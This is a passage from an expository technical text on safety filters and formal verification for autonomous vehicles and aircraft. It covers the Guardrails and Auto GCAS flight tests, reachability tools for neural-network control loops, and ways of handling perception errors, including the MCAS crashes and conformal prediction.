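Far from the limits, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot has control. It reaches 1 when the margin reaches zero, and the constant $\beta$ sets how quickly it rises. Suppose the pilot rolls towards a boundary at 60 degrees per second and the backup commands 20 degrees per second away from it. At $\lambda = 0.37$, the combined command is still a roll towards the boundary, at about 30 degrees per second. At $\lambda = 0.9$, it is a roll away from the boundary at 12 degrees per second. The aircraft may therefore keep rolling towards the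 boundary for a while after blending begins. The proof requires only that the backup has full control at the boundary, since the backup keeps the aircraft in the safe set from there.

The aircraft made five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed all 14 test points. The tests covered limits on load factor (the g-force on the pilot), altitude and position, separately and together. A human pilot flew the aircraft throughout and tried to break these limits.

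The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet, pushed against the ceiling, then dived and pushed against the floor, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. The pilot always kept some control because $\lambda$ never reached 1, and $\lambda$ fell quickly when the pilot turned away from a limit. While the pilot was pushing, however, $\lambda$ fluctuated and the aircraft bounced gently up and down. The filter also became active relatively far from the floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more authority, but chose to leave more of it with the pilot.

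In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. After about 25 seconds, the filter began to bank the aircraft and turned it until it flew parallel to the boundary. The pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the forbidden side for about 25 seconds, but by this time $\lambda$ was close to 1, and the aircraft barely rolled.

The hardest tests imposed all three kinds of limit at once. In one, the filter rolled the aircraft to a 75-degree bank to keep it out of the restricted airspace, overriding the pilot's attempts to bank the other way. The pilot flew clear, regained control, and turned back hard towards the boundary with the nose down. The aircraft reached the geofence and the altitude floor at about the same time. When the pilot pulled up sharply, the filter allowed the climb but limited the command to 4 g. In another test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for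 ten minutes but never crossed the geofence or the floor.

The load factor briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The filter capped the command on the assumption that the aircraft's response would approach the commanded value without overshooting, but the real response was more complicated. Setting the cap with a margin inside the limit would have absorbed the error.

The filter's model was much simpler, treating the aircraft as a point mass with zero angle of attack and no wind. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s in a 60-degree bank turns with a radius of about 2.35 km. If a 20 m/s wind blows towards the boundary and the aircraft begins its turn at the last moment the windless model allows, it will drift about 380 m past the boundary. Blending reduces this overshoot by starting the turn earlier, but the proof covers only the windless model. Singletary and colleagues cite other work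 on extending guarantees from simple models to full ones, but the flights don't establish such a guarantee for the aircraft.

Some tests also produced rapid losses of speed. The filter did not control airspeed, and no limit in the tests covered it. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

Fourteen successful tests alone provide little evidence about rare failures. If the tests were independent and equally difficult, a filter that failed 19% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all of them. The tests do show that the method runs on a real fighter jet and withstands deliberate attack. All of them had people at the controls, although Singletary and colleagues intend the filter for AI pilots too.

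### Automatic ground collision avoidance

A simpler filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has been in service on F-16s since 2014. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5 g. It holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear, so it is a latched Simplex filter with the pilot as the main controller.

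Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

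The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order reflects how a filter can fail in service. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it must not act when a system it depends on has failed. It must also stay inactive during landings and aerial refuelling. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, turn Auto GCAS off, or choose smaller safety buffers for low flying.

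False alarms are dangerous partly because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so, which would leave them unprotected. To find out when an intervention counts as unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last moment when recovery was possible. In the student's dive, 1.5 seconds corresponded to more than 1,300 feet of height.

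Test pilots trusted the system more when they knew that its reliability was 98%. That reliability would be far too low for an airliner's only protection against a catastrophe, but it can still be valuable in a backup, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has no better alternative.

Other forces have been buying this kind of protection. The US Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers to reduce crashes into terrain, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system on its F-16s that can take over from an unconscious pilot, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*. These purchases are evidence of military confidence, but they don't show how often the systems work. Measuring that would require counting all the dives in which a system should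 have acted, as well as its false alarms.

### How much a filter interferes

A safety filter must also let the system do its task. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters by how often they leave the main controller's commands unchanged. Backup CBF applies the barrier condition along the whole simulated backup trajectory. Model predictive shielding checks whether the system could follow the main controller for one more step and then safely switch to the backup. Gatekeeper also checks later switching times to find the longest that the main controller could safely continue.

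In one simulation, a robot was in a narrow hallway, and its backup plan was to hide in a side pocket. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. In another simulation, the hazard changed more slowly. A car drove in a clear motorway lane, and its backup plan was a lane change across the next lane, which had a moving obstacle in it.

| Filter | Main controller kept, hallway | Reached goal, hallway | Main controller kept, motorway | Average computing time, hallway / motorway |
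|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 / 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 / 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 / 3.6 ms |

The first two filters kept sending the robot back to its pocket, so it stayed safe but never reached the goal. On the motorway, they made the car change lanes unnecessarily. Kim and colleagues trace this to the way both filters judge the main controller, which is by whether the backup would work almost immediately. They also prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, given the same backup and a long enough search. The percentages are averages over only five simulated trials in each setting.

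The freedom that gatekeeper allows carries a risk that these simulations don't measure. Suppose a car's backup is to pull onto the hard shoulder at once, and the road ahead crosses a bridge with no shoulder. Model predictive shielding stops the car before the bridge. Gatekeeper calculates that the backup will work again on the far side and lets the car cross. If another vehicle does something unexpected while the car is on the bridge, the car has no checked escape. Gatekeeper also has to predict what the main controller will do over several seconds, which is reasonable if the controller is software with a known rule but much harder if it is a person.

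People may also care more about how a filter intervenes than how often. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 83 drivers in a realistic racing simulator. For 29 drivers, the filter took over completely at the last moment. For another 29, it made the smallest adjustment that satisfied a barrier condition. The remaining 25 had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their group's condition, and five more without help.

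The smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-moment filter, so it would score worse on the measure that Kim and colleagues use, the share of time without intervention. But its average change to the driver's inputs was much smaller, at 0.184 against 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. Drivers with the smooth filter also felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied.

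Both filters used the same learned estimate of safety, and their failure rates did not differ significantly. Drivers left the track far less often with the smooth filter than with no filter, but its effect on collisions was not statistically significant. Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter did not compromise drivers' sense of control, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Unassisted drivers reported slightly more control on average, and although the difference was not significant, that doesn't show there was no loss.

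Drivers may have disliked the last-moment filter partly because it took over with a neural network that nobody had trained to drive smoothly, and not only because it intervened late. Auto GCAS also intervenes late and abruptly, but pilots know its one manoeuvre from training and generally welcome it. Neither racing filter had a formal guarantee, because the safety estimate came from three weeks of trial and error in the simulator. Oh and colleagues also warn that long use could make drivers dependent on the help.

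### No permitted action

A barrier-function filter can require an action that the vehicle cannot perform. If a pedestrian steps out and the braking car's margin drops to −10 m at 20 m/s, the condition with $\alpha = 1$ requires 7.5 m/s² of braking, but the car can manage only 5 m/s². The optimisation then has no solution, and a program that only returns an error leaves the car without a command. A sensible design specifies a fallback in advance, such as full braking.

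*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) proposes two layers of safety. In one example, an object should stay 2 m away from a wall but must above all not hit it. If something pushes the object inside the 2 m, the filter resists more and more strongly as it nears the wall. The paper's examples place no limit on acceleration, so an object can stop in any distance. A real car has limited braking and needs enough room between the layers. If the outer layer allows for braking at 3 m/s² and the inner one for 5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 67 m for the outer layer and 40 m for the inner one. If a vehicle 50 m ahead stops dead, the outer layer is breached but the car still has room to avoid a crash.

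Separate filters can also require incompatible actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, the design may pull up and cross the geofence in the process. An integrated filter could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it is more expensive to develop. Guardrails avoids this particular conflict because it uses a single backup manoeuvre, a level turn, for both limits.

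### Late checks

The barrier condition must hold at every instant, but a computer checks it only at intervals. Suppose an engineer sets $\alpha = 20$ per second to keep interventions rare, and the filter runs ten times a second. At 20 m/s with 1 m of margin, the formula permits coasting. By the next check, the car has used 2 m of margin and can no longer stop in time. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter would have required braking at 4.75 m/s², and the car would have lost only about 10 cm of margin. Simulated backups have a similar problem, because the computer checks them at a finite number of points and the plant could cross a limit between those points.

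Gao and colleagues note that a robot and its surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so an action can be out of date before it begins. In the motorway simulation, Backup CBF took 27.9 ms on average, more than half of the 50 ms between updates. A guarantee also has to cover the slowest cases, which an average doesn't show. The filter can allow for a known delay by checking the state the plant will have reached when the action takes effect. If a calculation overruns, a backup-based filter can fall back on the last manoeuvre it checked, provided the surroundings have behaved as predicted.

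### Wrong models

A filter can run on time and find a permitted action but still fail because its model is wrong. The slippery road in the previous section allows only 4 m/s² of braking. If a filter's model assumes 5 m/s², then at 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle it would command only 3.75 m/s², even though a crash is already unavoidable. Errors in measuring the state, covered in the section after next, can cause the same kind of failure.

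Designers usually allow for such errors by assuming a worst case at every moment, which makes the filter cautious when large disturbances are rare and brief. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) instead assumes a limit on the total disturbance over time. For each state, it calculates the smallest total disturbance that could cause a failure under a fixed fallback controller. If that total is at least $D$ at the start, the filter keeps the plant safe as long as the disturbances add up to less than $D$.

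In one simulation, short bursts exceeded the worst case that conventional filters were designed for, and some of those filters allowed collisions. Designing for a larger worst case made them safer but also made them interfere more. The filter with a total budget matched the safest of them and interfered less. However, the guarantee applies only to the exact effort values, which So and colleagues approximate with reinforcement learning. A fixed budget also suits gusts better than steady influences, because even a weak constant wind that the model omits will eventually use up the budget.

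## Proofs about loops that contain neural networks

A safety filter lets engineers leave the main controller unverified, but it needs a backup they understand. Some filters contain neural networks themselves, and engineers then have to prove something about the network. A neural network is a long formula arranged in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs using fixed weights and applies a simple function to the total. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, and an engineer can learn almost nothing from reading them about how the plant will move.

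### The network and the loop

An engineer can check a network outside a loop by proving that every input in some range gives an acceptable output. In a loop, each output changes the plant's state, which becomes the network's next input, so small errors can build up over many steps.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of tools for verifying such loops. One of its benchmarks comes from an aircraft collision avoidance system, in which nine small networks advise a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. In one case, another aircraft is about 130 feet below and the pilot is descending at 22.5 feet per second. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. They do if the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always chooses the worst one.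 The networks are the same either way, so checking them alone could not reveal the difference.

### Reachability step by step

The reachable set contains every state the loop could be in at a given time, over all allowed starts and disturbances. Computing it exactly is usually impractical, so tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain it:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
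2. Enclose every output that the network could give for states in that shape.
3. Push the states and outputs through the plant's equations, and enclose the results in a new shape.
4. Test whether the new shape overlaps any failure state. If it doesn't, return to step 2 until the time limit.

Suppose a robot is $x$ metres from a wall, and a network with one ReLU neuron tells it to move $u = \tfrac12\max(0, x)$ metres towards the wall. The next distance is $x - u$. The robot starts between 8 and 12 m away, so the network's output is between 4 and 6 m. Interval arithmetic subtracts the largest output from the smallest distance and the smallest output from the largest distance, which gives bounds of 2 and 8 m on the next distance. At the second step, the output is between 1 and 4 m, and the bounds are −2 and 7 m.

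| | True distances | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 to 12 m | 8 to 12 m |
| After one step | 4 to 6 m | 2 to 8 m |
| After two steps | 2 to 3 m | −2 to 7 m |

The robot can never hit the wall, because each move covers only half the remaining distance. The true range of distances halves with each move, but the computed box grows by half and soon includes a crash. The error comes from step 3, which pairs a robot 8 m away with the command for a robot 12 m away.

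*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) points out that an overlap like this is inconclusive. Showing that the system is unsafe requires an actual run that fails. CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, searches for a failing run by random simulation, then repeats it with reachability analysis because ordinary simulation can be inaccurate.

### Tighter enclosures

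A zonotope avoids the problem in the robot example by recording how quantities vary together. Write the starting distance as $10 + 2e$, where $e$ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The network's output is then $5 + e$, and the next distance is $(10 + 2e) - (5 + e) = 5 + e$, or exactly 4 to 6 m. After two steps it is $2.5 + 0.5e$, again exact. With more neurons, the method must add unknowns where a ReLU bends, and calculations slow down as these accumulate. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the unknowns and so can represent curved sets.

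Linear bounds enclose each neuron's function between two straight lines. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between −2 and 6, its output is at least $z$ and at most $0.75(z + 2)$. Graphics processors can propagate these bounds through very large networks quickly, but the bounds lose precision. At $z = 0$ the upper line is 1.5 too high, and later layers can magnify the error.

Many tools use Taylor models for the plant. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval that covers its error. For example, $x - x^3/6$ differs from $\sin x$ by less than 0.0003 for angles up to half a radian. Taylor models follow curved motion well, but a cubic polynomial in 12 variables can have 455 terms.

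Branch and bound splits a problem into smaller ones when its enclosure is too loose. Splitting the robot's starting interval into four 1 m pieces keeps every box at least 1 m from the wall after two steps, even with plain interval arithmetic. A tool can also split a ReLU at zero, since the function is linear on each side. The number of cases can grow exponentially: ten split neurons can produce 1,024 cases, and halving a 12-dimensional box along every dimension produces 4,096. Sasaki and colleagues note that even verifying a network alone is NP-complete, so computer scientists don't expect any method to be fast on every problem.

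### The ARCH-COMP benchmarks

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, tested five tools on 12 benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues kept the benchmarks in 2026, and the four returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts. Some benchmarks have several versions, so the results for one tool, CORA, cover 23 cases. CORA and another tool, CROWN-Reach, each settled 21 cases in 2026, 14 by proof and 7 by finding a failure. One of CORA's proofs, for a controller that balances a pole on a cart, covers a box of starting states 40% as wide as the specified one in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of its volume.

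The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof. The last column is for CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in September 2026. It solves a simplified, discrete-time version of each problem on a different computer, so its times are not directly comparable with the others.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
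| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 3.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 79.1 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 s | 135 s | 865 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 106 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | No proof | No result listed | No proof |

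The quadrotor shows how much the choice of enclosure matters. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting box into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach, another tool, could prove the property only for a starting box a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions.

Docking has fewer state variables and simple linear motion, yet it remains unsolved. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that rises with its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear specification. Another reason may be that some starting states are already close to the limit. At the corner of the starting box nearest the target, the spacecraft may be moving at 0.396 m/s, where the limit is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting velocities. CORA's enclosure also grew explosively over the 40 seconds, and changing the specification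 would not fix that.

A proof also depends on how the model connects the network to the plant. Most of the tools treat the network as reading the state at intervals and holding its output in between. The tool immrax treats it as responding continuously. With a continuous response, a pendulum controller that three other tools had proved correct in 2026 misses its target. A proof about one version therefore does not guarantee that the other will work when installed.

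### CLIPPER and discrete time

CLIPPER joins the network and plant equations for all time steps into one graph and passes linear bounds through it. This tracks how a late state depends on the starting state, which the robot's boxes did not do. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron or the plant's state at any step. In a test on two benchmarks with 96 pieces each, allowing splits partway through a run made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

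Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the part of the 2025 suite that it supports, 12 instances across nine systems. They count CLIPPER as solving ten, CORA eight, immrax seven, and three other tools four each. Four of the 12 specifications are false in discrete time, and for these a tool only had to compute a reachable set. Of the eight true specifications, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. CLIPPER improves more on older tools that also analyse the network and plant together. It took 79 seconds on the unicycle, while OvertPoly took over an hour and OVERTVerify four and a half hours.

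CORA still produced the tightest final set on six instances, and CLIPPER on two. CORA failed on the airplane, which has 12 state variables, and on attitude control, which has six. Akinwande and colleagues attribute these failures to its method, which needs more computation as the number of state variables and the size of the network grow. That can't be the whole explanation, because in continuous time CORA verified attitude control in 5 seconds and the 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds.

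The main restriction on CLIPPER's results is that they apply to discrete time. CLIPPER uses Euler's method, which assumes that each quantity changes at a constant rate throughout a time step. This approximation can change whether a specification is found true or false. In one benchmark, a controller must bring a cart on a spring to a target region within 5 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach prove in continuous time that two different controllers succeed, but Akinwande and colleagues list both specifications as false. With Euler steps of half a second, the amplitude of the cart's free oscillation triples over those 5 seconds, when it should stay constant.

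One of CLIPPER's six proofs is doubtful for a related reason. A third controller must keep the same cart within 2 units of the centre for 20 seconds, and the paper gives a time step of 1 second. If the cart starts at position $p$ with velocity $v$, three Euler steps take it to $2(v - p)$, and the controller can change that by at most 0.3. The permitted starts have $p \ge 0.6$ and $v \le -0.6$, so the cart is then at −2.1 or beyond, outside the limit, whatever the controller does. Either the printed step or the proof must be wrong. Four other tools found the same proof, so a misprint is more likely.

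### Competitions for networks alone

Verifiers can handle much larger networks outside a loop. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest with 25 benchmarks and seven ranked tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger one, with 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. Those networks ranged from about 100 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) to 138 million. A typical problem asks whether small changes to an image can alter its classification. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won both years.

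Second place in 2026 went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Like any program, a verifier can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers can identify a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A false proof on a hard problem could therefore go unnoticed.

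Rounding causes another difficulty, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers run networks with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample very close to the boundary of a property may be valid on one implementation and invalid on another. In 2026 they standardized the software used to check counterexamples, which makes verdicts repeatable but does not remove the problem. A proof about a vehicle's controller needs a margin for rounding or a verifier that accounts for the vehicle's arithmetic.

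### Training a certificate with the controller

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. The two navigation controllers in the table are the same size, but the developers trained the robust one on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one.

A more ambitious approach trains a Lyapunov or barrier function together with the controller. For the robot, let the barrier function be its distance from the wall, $h = x$. If $h$ is non-negative before a step, the step halves it, so it stays non-negative. This proves that the robot never hits the wall, whereas boxes failed after two steps.

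For harder plants, a second network can represent the function. Training adjusts both networks until the function satisfies its conditions at a large sample of states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, engineers add it to the training data and try again.

This check covers only one step at a time, so errors do not accumulate over a run. It also combines the controller, the plant and the certificate into one formula that a network verifier can analyse. VNN-COMP 2026 included two benchmarks of this kind. One has 80 problems about the stability of a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, with six inputs and a network of 275 parameters. The other has networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that a new method for discarding settled parts of a problem cut α,β-CROWN's total time on learned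 Lyapunov functions by more than half.

These sizes are small partly because the verifier must cover a whole region of states, which becomes much harder with each added variable. The quadrotor benchmark replaces the aircraft's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. To apply a proof to the original equations, an engineer would also have to bound the error in this approximation. Each problem in the benchmark covers only the states where the Lyapunov function lies between two values, so proving one does not establish stability across the whole region.

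### Undecidability and limited time

No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it will ever reach a given state, because a hybrid system can imitate a computer. Each line of a program becomes a mode of operation, and a continuous quantity equal to $2^{-n}$ can store a whole number $n$. Halving the quantity adds one to $n$, and doubling it subtracts one. The system reaches the mode for "stop" exactly when the program finishes, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish.

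Undecidability rules out a tool that answers every question correctly, but reachability tools can still give sound answers because they can leave some questions unanswered. Each enclosure contains all the states that the modelled loop could be in at that time. If no enclosure touches a failure state, the modelled loop cannot fail within the time covered. If one does, the tool can try a tighter enclosure or report that the result is inconclusive.

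A time limit also restricts what a proof guarantees. The cruise-control proof covers the 5 seconds after the car in front begins to brake. That car is still travelling at about 23 m/s when the 5 seconds end, so the proof does not cover what happens when it stops. Engineers can sometimes remove the limit by showing that a later enclosure fits inside the starting set. The proof then already covers everything the loop can do from that point on, so the loop remains safe for as long as the model holds.

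### Verified networks and real vehicles

Controllers in the ARCH-COMP suite have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Of the loops that the tools proved correct, the cart on a spring has the largest network, with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each and about 21,000 parameters. The largest network in VNN-COMP, an image classifier called VGG-16, has more than 6,000 times as many parameters. It takes 150,528 numbers as input, though some problems in its benchmark alter only a single pixel.

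Present tools can verify loops with small controllers that receive a few measured quantities, such as speed and distance, but they are far from verifying a whole loop in which a large network drives directly from video. One full-HD colour camera frame contains about 6.2 million numbers, and a driverless car has several cameras. Carmakers rarely publish the sizes of the networks in their vehicles, which prevents an exact comparison with the verified controllers.

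Faster network verifiers may not be enough to close this gap. On the unicycle benchmark, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons had inputs that could be either positive or negative during CLIPPER's first pass. Most of the imprecision came from the plant's equations, and CLIPPER never split a neuron in the 12 instances. Larger networks would add their own errors to those from the plant.

For now, engineers can verify parts of a system separately. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers verified the networks that interpret sonar data and some aspects of the closed loop. They also recomputed reachable sets during operation, because nobody could know the currents in advance.

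## When sensors and perception are wrong

The proofs about the braking car treat its distance and speed as known, but a real controller has only estimates of them. Suppose the sensors read 45 m and 20 m/s. With braking of 5 m/s², the formula $h = d - v^2/(2a)$ gives a margin of 5 m. If the distance may be wrong by up to 2 m and the speed by up to 1 m/s, the car could be 43 m away and travelling at 21 m/s:

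$$h = 43 - \frac{21^2}{10} = 43 - 44.1 = -1.1 \text{ m}.$$

Together, the two errors take 6.1 m off the apparent 5 m safety margin, so the car may already be unable to stop in time. Most of the loss comes from the speed error, whose effect grows with speed. At 30 m/s, the same two errors would take off 8.1 m.

Engineers can deal with sensor and perception errors by proving safety for every state consistent with the readings, by assuming a limit on the errors and checking during operation that it holds, or by calculating a safety margin from past errors.

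### Safety for every possible state

A filter for the braking car can use the lowest margin among all states consistent with its readings. At a measured 20 m/s, it would then require a measured distance of at least 46.1 m instead of 40 m. More complicated loops need a computer to find the worst case.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, adapted the Hamilton–Jacobi method to do this. The standard calculation assumes that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues instead take a controller that engineers have already designed and join it to the sensor and the estimator. The only remaining inputs are the disturbance $w$ and the estimation error $e$, and an imaginary opponent chooses both:

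$$J(x) = \min_{e,\,w}\ \min_{0 \le t \le T} m(x(t)).$$

As before, $m$ is the margin in each state. If $J(x)$ is positive, no permitted combination of errors and disturbances can cause a failure within time $T$. The method checks a given controller but does not solve the harder problem of finding the best controller for an uncertain state.

Lin and colleagues studied an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, which must stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates its position and heading from a camera on the wing. They measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator, then set error bounds that covered increasing shares of them. For an aircraft starting on the centre line, they proved safety with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7%, the controller was unsafe, but other settings of its two gains were safe. Too strong a gain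 on position made the aircraft over-correct when the position estimate was wrong. Too strong a gain on heading let it drift off course while it appeared aligned.

The proof is cautious because it lets the opponent hold the error at its worst value for all 20 seconds, but it does not cover the 0.32% of errors that fall outside the bounds. If the camera took one picture a second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain at least one such error, though a single bad estimate might do no harm.

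Random testing is a poor substitute for this calculation. In a second case, a rover navigates in the dark, and its possible position error grows by 0.1 m per second along each axis until it turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state on a grid, but the simulations missed many states from which a collision was possible. Random errors tend to cancel out, so they rarely produce the series of errors in one direction that a collision may require. The exact calculation also showed how long the rover could safely leave its lights off.

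Lin and colleagues argue that assuming bounded errors loses no generality, because engineers can always choose a bound large enough to cover every error in deployment. But nobody knows that bound in advance, and a bound that large may leave no state that counts as safe. If a camera system misses a pedestrian altogether and reports a clear road, allowing for 2 m of error does not help.

### Checking the error bound during operation

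A controller can detect some violations of an error bound by comparing successive readings. Suppose the car's sensor measures 45 m to an obstacle, accurate to 2 m, and the car is coasting toward it at between 19 and 21 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the car must be between 40.9 and 45.1 m from the obstacle. If the next reading is 41.5 m, the true distance is between 40.9 and 43.5 m, a narrower range than either reading gives alone. If the next reading is 48 m, no distance fits both readings, so an assumption has failed. But this check misses constant errors, because a sensor that always reads 6 m too long still produces consistent readings.

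Comparing two sensors can expose a constant error in one of them. The MCAS flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX made no such comparison. It pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high, but it took that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. MCAS acted on the false reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019, the left sensor read about 75 degrees and the right about 15.

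In both crashes, the software applied its rule correctly to false information. A proof that MCAS lowered the nose whenever the measured angle was too high would have been valid but would not have prevented either crash. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor is wrong, and it fails if both have the same error. Disabling MCAS is an option only because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A driverless car that detects a fault in its only distance sensor still has to do something, such as pull over.

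Other warning signs come from the sensor itself. Gao and colleagues list the share of saturated pixels, the rate of dropped camera frames, and the residual, which is the difference between the reading an estimator predicted and the one it received.

A single error bound is often too crude for a camera system, because an error that is harmless in one state can be fatal in another. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) defines a perception contract as a set of pairs of true and estimated states. A pair belongs in the contract only if acting on the estimate keeps the system inside its invariant set.

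Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s estimates its distance from an obstacle ten times a second. It brakes fully if the estimate is 42 m or less, and otherwise coasts. At a true distance of 60 m, any estimate is safe until the next check. At 41 m, an estimate of 43 m makes the car coast to 39 m, which is too close to stop in time. The contract therefore allows any estimate at 60 m, but at 41 m it allows only estimates of 42 m or less.

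Engineers can prove that the car stays safe if its perception meets the contract, but they can only test whether the perception meets it. This is because no formal specification determines which images correspond to which true states, as Astorga and colleagues explain. The tests can still reveal when a system is likely to fail. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which studies an aircraft landing and a drone flying through gates, identifies a low sun as one condition that could make vision-based control unsafe.

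A car on the road has only an estimate of the true state, so it cannot check such a contract directly. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) reverse the contract. Given an estimate, their method finds the true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the riskiest of these were the true state. They tested this on simulated cruise control in various weather conditions. Of 45 scenarios where the original system became unsafe, the correction kept 33 safe, and corrected scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to learning the sets of possible states from data, which does not guarantee that a set contains the true state.

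### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a margin with a stated probability of being large enough. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its uses in autonomous systems. One attraction is that the method treats the perception system as a black box.

Suppose engineers have recorded how far a camera system overestimated a distance on 19 separate drives, and the three largest errors are 1.6, 1.9 and 3.4 m. With $n$ recorded errors and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the margin is the error in position

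$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

when they are listed from smallest to largest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 90% coverage, this is position $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the margin is 1.9 m. A reading of 45 m on a new drive then means that the obstacle is at least 43.1 m away, with a probability of at least 90%. At exactly 20 m/s, the braking margin is at least 3.1 m with the same probability.

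The rule works because, when all 20 errors are ranked by size, the new error is equally likely to have any rank. It exceeds 1.9 m only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 10%. This reasoning requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any sequence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, even though each card dealt changes what is left in the pack.

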